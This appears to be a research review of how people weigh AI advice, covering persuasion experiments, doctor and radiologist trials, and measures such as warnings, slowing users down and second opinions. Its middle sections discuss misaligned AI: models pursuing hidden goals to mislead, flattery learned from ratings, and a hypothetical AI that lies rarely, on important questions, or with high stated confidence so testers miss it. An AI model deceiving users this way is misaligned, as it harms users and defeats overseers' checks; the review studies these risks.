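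*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 effect sizes from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that, on average, AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Results also varied widely between the studies behind this average. Most of the effect sizes came from single written messages, several of them by GPT-3, and Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. One of the seven studies is an early version of the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the meta-analysis and that experiment aren't independent. The meta-analysis is good evidence that AI hasn't always been a superhuman persuader, but it has little bearing on whether a newer model wins more arguments in a live conversation,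 as GPT-5 did against untrained human advisers.

### Models told to mislead and models that choose to

Researchers gave every misleading AI in these studies its goal, so the experiments are almost no evidence of how often an AI would try to mislead anyone. They are still reasonable evidence of how vulnerable people are, because participants see only the messages, and the same message will have the same effect whether the goal behind it came from a researcher, a company or a flaw in training.

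The conditions most like a misaligned AI gave the model a hidden goal but no list of tactics. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, that version did as much harm as the one with the list, and in the DeepMind study it usually changed minds about as often as the version instructed to manipulate. So an AI with a bad goal wouldn't need to be taught how to manipulate people, only to be good at conversation, which developers want anyway.

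In some ways the experiments probably understate the danger. Researchers assigned sides at random, so their models had to defend hopeless positions like the one about the sourdough starter. A misaligned AI could avoid such questions and mislead people only on topics they know little about, where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage for the truth. It could also be useful for months before it started misleading people.

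In other ways, these experiments may overstate how well a misaligned AI would mislead people. The models were allowed to lie freely, but a deployed system that lied as much would risk being caught by its developer or by users who checked. It might have to mislead people with true statements, as in the earlier example of the researcher funded by a drug company. The advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied solely on misleading but technically true statements in just 1.4% of chats. Costello and colleagues came closer to testing this when they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information. The average increase in belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory. When it argued for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as usual.

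The models' refusals to mislead people are also weak evidence of how a misaligned AI would behave. When the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. That is a safeguard against people who want to misuse the model, but a misaligned AI would be following a goal it had acquired in training rather than somebody else's bad instructions.

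These studies also provide little evidence about an AI that misleads people without planning to, such as the home-improvement assistant that learned to give agreeable answers. But Jones and colleagues found that when the AI's first message flattered the participant, its odds of winning the argument were about two and a half times as high, even after accounting for how the participant had opened the conversation. They didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, an assistant that learned to flatter because users rate flattery highly would also become more persuasive when it was wrong.

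## What is lost when good AI advice is ignored?

People who ignore good AI advice can lose half or more of the accuracy it would add, and the loss grows as AI improves relative to its users. In a trial published in 2026, doctors working alone listed the right diagnosis for 37% of difficult kidney cases, compared with 58% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77% for GPT-5 alone. Some caution made sense, because GPT-5 was still wrong on nearly a quarter of the cases. Researchers can measure how often AI advice is wrong, but the right amount of caution also depends on how often an AI misleads people on purpose, which they mostly can't measure.

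### Seven advisers and a benchmark

Most advice experiments can't show exactly how much accuracy people lose, because nobody knows the best answer people could have given with the information they had. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca and colleagues calculated that best answer for each response. In two experiments, 89 people in Milan watched a cloud of dots for half a second, in which some dots moved in one direction and the rest jumped about at random. Participants marked the direction and stated how likely they were to be within 10 degrees of it. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction.

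A program built seven advisers from each participant's own record, and the participant spent 54 rounds with each adviser. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. The other five matched the participant's accuracy. Of these, one was 20 points more confident than the participant, one was 20 points less confident, two differed in whether they were more confident when they were right, and the last was a copy of the participant. In the second experiment, a screen also showed participants how accurate and confident they and each adviser were.

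The benchmark was a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. It calculated the most probable direction from the same answers, confidence ratings and feedback that the participant had. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate participants were than the model.

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, abilities disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
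| Equally accurate, confidence shows when it is right | 8 | 6 |
| Copy of the participant | 4 | 4 |
| Equally accurate, less confident | 4 | No clear loss |
| Equally accurate, more confident | 3 (not significant) | No clear loss |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 (not significant) | No clear loss |
| Equally accurate, confidence uninformative | 0 | No clear loss |

Advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51% in the first experiment and from 43% to 53% in the second. With the most accurate adviser, participants in the first experiment gained 16 percentage points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better by copying all of the adviser's answers. The model would have done better still by using the participants' answers to correct some of the adviser's mistakes.

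The paper reports an average of 13% in unrealized gains, with a range of 2 to 28%, but these figures seem to describe the whole possible improvement, including the part people achieved. With the most accurate adviser, for instance, people gained 16 points and missed 12, for a total of 28. Averaged over the seven advisers in the first experiment, people missed about 4.6 points, or a third of the possible improvement.

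Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, although advisers were on average as accurate as participants. Even the most accurate adviser got less than half the weight in the first experiment. Not knowing who was more accurate doesn't explain this, because participants in the first experiment correctly rated that adviser as better than themselves, and telling participants everyone's abilities in the second barely improved how they used advice.

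Zonca and colleagues blame two errors. People tend to overweight their own judgment, and they fail to apply what they know about an adviser in general to the answer at hand. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the second error to admitting that an adviser usually knows more, but too often deciding that this case is an exception.

People also responded too little to accuracy and too much to confidence. In the fitted model, an adviser 20 points more accurate than the participant got about 6 points more weight, compared with about 17 under the benchmark. An adviser who was 20 points more confident, but no more accurate, also got about 6 points more. An AI could therefore gain as much influence by sounding more confident as by being more accurate.

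On average, the discount looks like a decent defense against the least accurate adviser, since people's accuracy didn't fall and they missed almost nothing, but results varied widely. The third of participants furthest from the benchmark gained 0 to 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 points with the least accurate one. The third closest to it gained 13 points on average, and 7 even from the least accurate adviser. Part of this difference arises because the researchers sorted people by how well they used advice. Still, the group that made the least use of good advice was also the one that lost accuracy when the advice was bad.

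These advisers had no motives, and participants learned the right answer after every round, which chatbot users rarely do.

### People and AI together

Research on people working with AI usually compares how well the person does alone, the AI does alone, and the two do together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

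The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate alone, and together they reached 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate alone, and together they reached 90%.

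Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, people are better at deciding when to follow AI advice on tasks where they need less help.

The average shortfall could come from people relying on AI too much or too little, but too much reliance can't explain it where the AI is better than people and the task is to choose an answer. Someone who accepted every answer in such a task would match the AI's score. To score lower, people must have replaced more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. This is fairly strong evidence that people overrode good AI advice too often in these tasks, though most of the systems studied are older than today's chatbots.

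Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 told participants the correct answers as they went along. With this feedback, humans and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two alone. Without it, they scored 0.17 below. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with scores 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without.

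None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about them may explain the difference. The researchers seem to have become more cautious about it, as they titled the version published in September 2026 *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

People in the dot experiments got feedback hundreds of times and still discounted advice, which seems to contradict this work. But their advisers gave no explanations, and Berger and colleagues found no sign that feedback helped without explanations. Perhaps feedback mostly teaches people which reasons to believe. They learn from a score alone that an adviser is good, which participants in Milan already knew.

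Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that advice improved people's decisions, but on average people with advice did not outperform whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. When more money was at stake, people were slower but not noticeably more accurate.

### Doctors with better advice than they used

The kidney trial is one of the clearest cases of professionals underusing accurate advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, up to ten written cases. One group worked alone, while the other gave their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

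In 178 answers, the doctor had missed the diagnosis and GPT-5 had found it. Doctors corrected 85 of these (48%) and left 93 wrong. This measures wasted advice more directly than a comparison of averages does, because the right answer was on the doctor's screen in every case.

Wrong suggestions did little damage. Only one of the doctors' 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so we can't use them to calculate how often doctors resist wrong advice.

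The doctors with AI were right 25% of the time before they saw its suggestions, compared with 37% for the doctors working alone. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the two groups' final scores is therefore a better estimate of what the AI added than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians had an hour for up to six cases, and half of them could also use a language model alongside their usual resources. Those with the model scored 76%, and the others scored 74%. The model was GPT-4, which scored 92% on its own, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The physicians had to question the model themselves, so some may never have seen its best answer.

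The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that their AI described where its analysis agreed and disagreed with theirs, and commented on each point. The last column of the table shows how far the combination closed the gap between the person's score and the AI's.

| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
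| Kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37% | 58% | 77% | About half |
| General medicine (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% | About a tenth |
| General medicine (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | About 90% | Half to two thirds |
| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% | About three quarters |

These are mostly written cases with a single known answer. Real patients can have incomplete records and several illnesses at once, and a doctor may have information about them that the AI lacks.

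In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

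Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same faint shadow, the AI's agreement adds little, but the radiologist treats it as a second opinion. In the researchers' model, underweighting alone could only reduce the benefit of the advice, but ignoring the overlap can make a diagnosis worse. In the experiment, diagnoses did get worse when the AI was unsure.

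They conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. That would stop radiologists from wasting the AI's advice, but it would remove the person who might catch its errors from the cases the AI handles.

Some teams use their AI's advice well. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI both became more accurate with each other's support. Evidence on forecasters is much more limited. The national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested gave algorithmic advice little weight and forecast less accurately than the public, but they made only three forecasts.

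Professionals may also discount an AI less as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking so carefully.

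### Why a fixed discount gets more expensive

A person who always moves 30% of the way toward advice keeps 70% of their own error, however good the adviser becomes. The table shows this for someone whose guesses at used-car prices typically miss by £1,000. The last column uses the best-weight formula, so it assumes the AI is honest and unbiased.

| AI's typical error | User's typical error at a weight of 0.3 | User's typical error at the best weight |
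|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £762 | £707 |
| £500 | £716 | £447 |
| £300 | £706 | £287 |
| £100 | £701 | £100 |

Discounting the AI's advice adds £55 to the typical error in the user's final estimate when the AI is only as accurate as the user, and about £600 when the AI's typical error is £100. The user also gains almost nothing from progress in AI, because cutting the AI's error from £500 to £100 reduces the error in the user's final estimate by only £15. Even the British GPs who gave a cancer-risk calculator an unusually high weight of 0.54 kept nearly half of their own error.

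Much the same happens when the answer is a diagnosis instead of a number. Suppose doctors who would be right 37% of the time alone ignore a random half of an AI's answers and accept the rest. If the AI is right 77% of the time, they would be right 57% of the time, which is very close to what doctors in the kidney trial achieved and 20 points lower than if they accepted every answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they would lose 29 points.

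This loss could still be justified if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than missing a right one. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then in 100 cases with the AI that was 77% accurate, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in about 48, and the reverse would be true in 8 or 9. Ignoring the AI is therefore better only if being misled does nearly six times as much harm as missing a correction.

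| AI's accuracy | Points lost by ignoring half its answers | How many times worse being misled must be for ignoring it to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 77% | 20 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 29 | 32 |

In practice, cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, which would push these ratios higher. A ratio of 32 seems implausible for honest mistakes, because they occur on trivial and serious questions alike. A manipulative AI could reach it by lying only when a lie would do the most harm, so the case for discounting a very accurate AI depends almost entirely on the risk that it deceives people on purpose.

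### How often AI advice is wrong

Measured error rates vary widely between subjects, partly because researchers count different things. GPT-5 missed the diagnosis in about 23% of the kidney cases, which Bentegeac and colleagues chose for their complexity. When Jones and colleagues had the same model argue for the right answers to quiz questions, it said something false in 5% of chats. In the British trial of personal advice, 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful.

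An error rate alone is not enough to calculate how much to trust a chatbot with the formula. A 23% error rate is much lower than the 63% for doctors working alone on the same kind of case, while a 5% error rate would be poor for questions about bus times. A user also needs to know how the AI compares with their own judgment on the question at hand, and how large its errors are.

Everyday use provides limited evidence, because usually nobody records the right answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual medical visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The clinicians had seen the list, so it may have influenced some of those choices.

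AI advice can also lean consistently in one direction, so that users' mistakes no longer cancel out. *OptimismBench* (2026) asks models opposite questions about the same scenario to test their forecasts for bias. The bias it finds has little to do with flattery, since the forecasts moved by less than two points when the researchers changed the subject of the scenario from "a person" to "you".

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, irrelevant cues changed the investments that models recommended, even though the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct. A user who checked those estimates would find nothing wrong and might trust the recommendation more.

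Models may also misjudge their own reliability. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that five models, now old, overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60%. Participants in the dot experiments gave more weight to advisers who sounded more confident, so an overconfident AI can gain more influence than its accuracy justifies, even if no one intends it.

### Why deliberate deception is harder to count

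Researchers need only the right answers to count an AI's errors, but to count its lies they also need to know why it gave the wrong ones. An assistant might recommend an expensive fund because of an irrelevant cue, a commission for the operator or a goal it picked up in training, and the recommendation would look the same in each case.

User complaints are limited evidence of how often AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, fail or deceive people. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies the failures that people reported with these agents. Unwarranted confidence accounted for 3.6% of the reports, and giving in to the user despite contrary evidence for 1.4%. Deceptive behavior is a separate category. These percentages are shares of the reports, not rates of failure, and people can report only the failures they notice, which makes successful deception the least likely to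 be reported.

Researchers can learn something about the motives behind advice by changing who benefits from it and seeing whether the advice changes. *OptimismBench* tested for flattery this way by changing "a person" to "you". Someone could test a savings assistant similarly by switching which fund pays the commission. This works only if the tester can guess what the AI or its operator wants, and testers would not think to check for a goal that nobody intended.

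Rare lies are also easy to miss among honest errors. Suppose an AI lies in one answer in 1,000, as in the earlier example where it lied about only one important question, and makes honest errors in 5% of the rest. Testers who check 3,000 typical answers would expect to find about 150 honest errors and three lies, with nothing to distinguish the lies from the errors. Their sample also has a 5% chance of containing no lies, and if they test only ordinary questions, they will find none.

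A more accurate AI would make this problem easier. If the same AI made honest mistakes in only 0.1% of its answers, the testers would find about six wrong answers, three of them lies, and could investigate each one.

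## What makes people more selective about AI advice?

Few tested measures make people much better at telling good AI advice from bad. Most mainly change how much advice people follow. Paying people for correct answers and immediately telling them whether each one was right produced the largest improvement, raising selectivity from 8 points to 35 in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Making people think before they accept an AI's answer also seems to help. Explanations and second opinions have helped less, and warnings about an adviser's motives can lead people to reject good advice.

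Researchers call the goal "appropriate reliance", which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Appropriate reliance differs from accuracy. If an AI is right three quarters of the time, people can become more accurate just by following it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. They can also become more selective without becoming more accurate. Because the AI's right answers are three times as common as its wrong ones, a one-percentage-point fall in how often people follow right advice cancels the accuracy gained from a three-point fall in how often they follow wrong advice.

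### Warning people about the adviser

Jaquiery tested warnings about advisers' motives in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis that contains the evolutionary simulations. Participants estimated the dates of historical events by placing a marker on a timeline. They then saw an adviser's marker, rated the advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive, and gave a final answer. Jaquiery told them that one adviser would give the best advice it could and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". But a computer generated both advisers' answers in the same way, close to the true date. Participants got no feedback while using these advisers.

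In the first experiment, 17 people gave a weight of 0.67 to the trusted adviser and 0.48 to the suspect one. In the second, 46 people met a new adviser on every question, from either a trusted or a suspect group, and the weights were 0.55 and 0.44. These figures cover only advice that participants rated as honest. Participants also rated more of the suspect advisers' answers as deceptive and gave those answers very little weight (0.06 in the second experiment), so the total fall in advice-taking was presumably larger.

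None of this caution helped, because there was no bad advice to reject. In the first experiment, the advisers missed the true date by about 8 years on average, while participants' initial answers missed by about 19. The best-weight formula gives both advisers a weight of roughly 0.85. Participants reduced their error by 9.7 years with the trusted adviser and 6.2 with the suspect one. In the second experiment, the reductions were 5.0 and 3.3 years. The difference between advisers could be due to chance in both experiments.

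Participants were also more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own answer, especially if it came from a suspect adviser. The advisers were accurate enough that a large disagreement usually meant the participant was badly wrong, so the warning made people miss some of the corrections they most needed.

The experiments show that a general warning makes people give less weight to good advice, even when they believe it is honest. The design can't show whether a warning makes people more selective when an adviser misleads them on some questions. The samples were also small, although the first experiment repeated an earlier one with the same result.

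A warning that appears only when an AI does something suspicious might work better. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a browser tool that monitors a conversation for flattery, favoritism toward particular brands and three other manipulative behaviors. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them. Without the tool, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. A briefing beforehand had no significant effect.

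That 18-point fall is promising, but it covers only steered advice. If the warnings also made people follow the chatbot's ordinary advice 18 points less often, people were no more selective than before. The tool can also make mistakes, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a faulty monitor turned people away from accurate information. Labels that disclose a motive may not be enough either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a shopping experiment in which marking products as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect of an AI that promoted them.

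### Slowing people down

"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they accept a recommendation. The best-known test of them with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analyzed data from 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

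With immediate suggestions, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. We can use these reported figures to estimate how often people followed the AI when it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so if r is people's accuracy in those cases, then 0.75 × r + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.56, and r is 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the designs that slowed people down.

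| | Suggestion shown at once | People slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Selectivity | about 8 points | about 19 points |
| Right answers overall | 56% | 57% |

Slowing people down more than doubled their selectivity but barely changed their overall accuracy, because a small loss when the AI was right cancelled most of the gain when it was wrong. It also undid less than half of the damage from the AI's mistakes. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI were right 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people slowed down by the design.

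The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment supports a 30-second wait as much as it supports answering first. A possible drawback of answering first is that people may then defend their answer, as some physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues may have done.

Newer tests of forcing are discouraging. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues added a required written response to their timely warnings, people followed 63.0% of the steered advice, which was not significantly different from the rate with no tool. They also cite a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People also don't much like being slowed down. In the meal experiment, those who most wanted to keep using their version of the system tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company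 that chose its design by customer satisfaction might well choose one that protects users less from bad advice.

### Explanations

An explanation should help people be selective if it lets them see that an answer is wrong, but often it just makes the answer more convincing. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or all of these.

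| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Selectivity | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| All of these, each explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

People were 5 points more accurate with the fullest display than with the AI's verdict alone, but only about 1 point more selective. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from following a mostly correct AI more often. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been right 75% of the time.

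When the separate verdicts agreed, showing people the agreement raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and the share of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. Selectivity, the gap between the two shares, fell from about 8 points to 5. The researchers had picked the cars so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. When the verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict did not change what they did.

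These explanations described how the AI reached its verdict, which gave buyers little new evidence about the car. Explanations seem to be more useful when they make an answer easy to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A list of the fees a fund charges, with a link to the official document, might be easy enough to check, but three paragraphs on why the fund suits a cautious investor would not be.

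People reject advice when the reasons for it are bad enough. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 people in Britain considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. An AI recommended the selfish option and gave sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, which included sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. With no reasons, people moved about 7 points toward the AI's recommendation on a 100-point scale. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none. With absurd reasons, people moved about 7 points away from the recommendation.

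This selectivity is real, with a gap of 14 points between unexplained and absurdly explained advice, but it would stop only a very clumsy manipulator. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as nothing in the answer raises a red flag, and an AI can avoid red flags by giving no reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), later published as *Justification optional*, similarly found that giving reasons made moral advice no more persuasive to its 1,269 participants, whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human adviser.

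Reasons probably matter more on factual questions that people feel sure about. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI that argued for the wrong answer was far more persuasive than a bare hint, so reasons can also make bad advice more convincing.

### Accuracy and confidence figures

Telling people how accurate an adviser is can help them choose between advisers. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People used every source more when they knew its accuracy, and used the more accurate sources most. In the dot experiments by Zonca and colleagues, however, disclosing everyone's abilities barely improved how people used advice.

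However, an AI's overall accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Someone who learns that an AI is right 95% of the time will sensibly follow it more, including on the 5% it gets wrong. To be selective, they need a signal that varies from answer to answer, such as the AI's confidence.

In principle this could work very well. Suppose an AI reports high confidence on five eighths of its answers, and is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest, which makes it right 75% of the time overall. A person who followed only the high-confidence answers would follow 75% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, for a selectivity of 50 points, more than any of the measures above achieved.

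Showing people the AI's confidence has had mixed results. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites several other studies in which displaying the AI's uncertainty or its likelihood of being correct helped people tell right advice from wrong.

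The confidence signal is also useful only if the AI reports it accurately and honestly. If an overconfident AI reports high confidence in every answer, people can't use the signal to decide which advice to follow. A manipulative AI could report its highest confidence in its lies. A separate system could estimate the confidence instead, if it had learned from answers that somebody had checked.

### Second opinions

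One way to deal with doubtful advice is to ask someone else. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had 428 people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI that was wrong on 5 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw another person's judgment of every review. These participants followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

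By rough estimates from Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant without a second opinion would follow 87% of the AI's right answers and 79% of its wrong ones. If a person who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the participant would follow about 67% and 55%. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, would rise from 8 points to about 12, but the participant would also reject much more good advice. In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar when the second opinion supposedly came from another AI.

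A third experiment let people decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second source mostly agreed with the AI. This suggests that some people have a sense of when an answer needs checking.

Agreement between AIs strongly influences people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people in Japan to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether people would want a second date. Participants answered first and then saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. The table covers the groups with three AIs, on questions where a participant's first answer differed from the AI majority's.

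| Task and panel | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one AI dissents | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Income, all agree | 90% | 79% | 11 points |
| Reoffending, one AI dissents | 31% | 25% | 6 points |
| Reoffending, all agree | 54% | 58% | −4 points |
| Dating, one AI dissents | 37% | 35% | 2 points |
| Dating, all agree | 59% | 68% | −9 points |

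When one AI on a panel disagreed with the others, people were much less likely to abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. The changes in selectivity are small and inconsistent by comparison, and the negative figures may be noise. Relying more on unanimous panels is sensible because they were right more often. On two of the tasks, people with three AIs were more accurate than people with one, and having five didn't improve accuracy further.

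*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a similar pattern in quiz teams that could consult two AIs. Teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but did so more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

Agreement between AI systems is stronger evidence when the systems make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

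*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation c reduces the error variance to (1 + 2c)/3 of one forecaster's. This cuts the typical error by about 32% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8% at 0.77.

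A second system is therefore most useful against a fault that only the first one has. A general chatbot with no stake in the savings app's commission could well point out that the fund is expensive. It would be less likely to correct a mistake that both systems had learned from the same training material. A second assistant also wouldn't help the homeowner with the £8,000 bathroom if both assistants had learned to flatter and the homeowner told them the figure first.

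### Feedback and spot checks

Feedback about right answers has a stronger record than most of these measures. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it also made people easier to mislead if the AI had been right until then. The main difficulty is getting this feedback. It takes decades to see how a pension choice turns out, and some questions, like whether to forgive a friend, never get a settled answer. Other questions come up only once, so people learn the answer too late to use it.

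Users can partly get around this by asking an AI questions whose answers they already know. If an AI is wrong half the time, five such questions have a 97% chance of revealing at least one error. If it is wrong 23% of the time, as GPT-5 was on the kidney cases, it takes about thirteen questions for the same chance. But people can't check an AI this way on the subjects where they need help, and it may be much less accurate there. An AI that misleads people only on important decisions would pass all of these checks.

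People also have to act on what they learn about an AI's reliability. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 participants put their own questions to an AI that gave either useful or useless answers. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, for example, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Participants rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice on a moral dilemma, and which version gave it made no detectable difference to participants' answers. After that one plausible answer, the useless version's average rating rose to about zero.

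This may be reasonable for moral advice, which people can assess on its merits, but it would be dangerous for factual claims that they can't assess. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did become warier of an adviser that had been wrong, but only if they had seen the correct answers.

Checking the advice itself is often better than testing the adviser. The savings customer could look up the fund's fees and past returns in its official documents and would find the two bad years that the assistant left out. This takes time, so it makes sense mainly for important decisions.

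### Differences between people and the effects of training

Slowing people down seems to work best for those who enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants in half by this trait. By the same calculation as before, selectivity rose from about 8 points to 24 among people who enjoy such thinking, and from about 7 to 13 among the others. For the second group, the fall in following wrong advice was not statistically significant. In the study of psychiatric risk decisions, forcing was also least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

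However, enjoying effortful thinking did not protect people by itself. When the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, people who enjoy such thinking followed 77% of its wrong suggestions, while the others followed 50% and more often made mistakes of their own.

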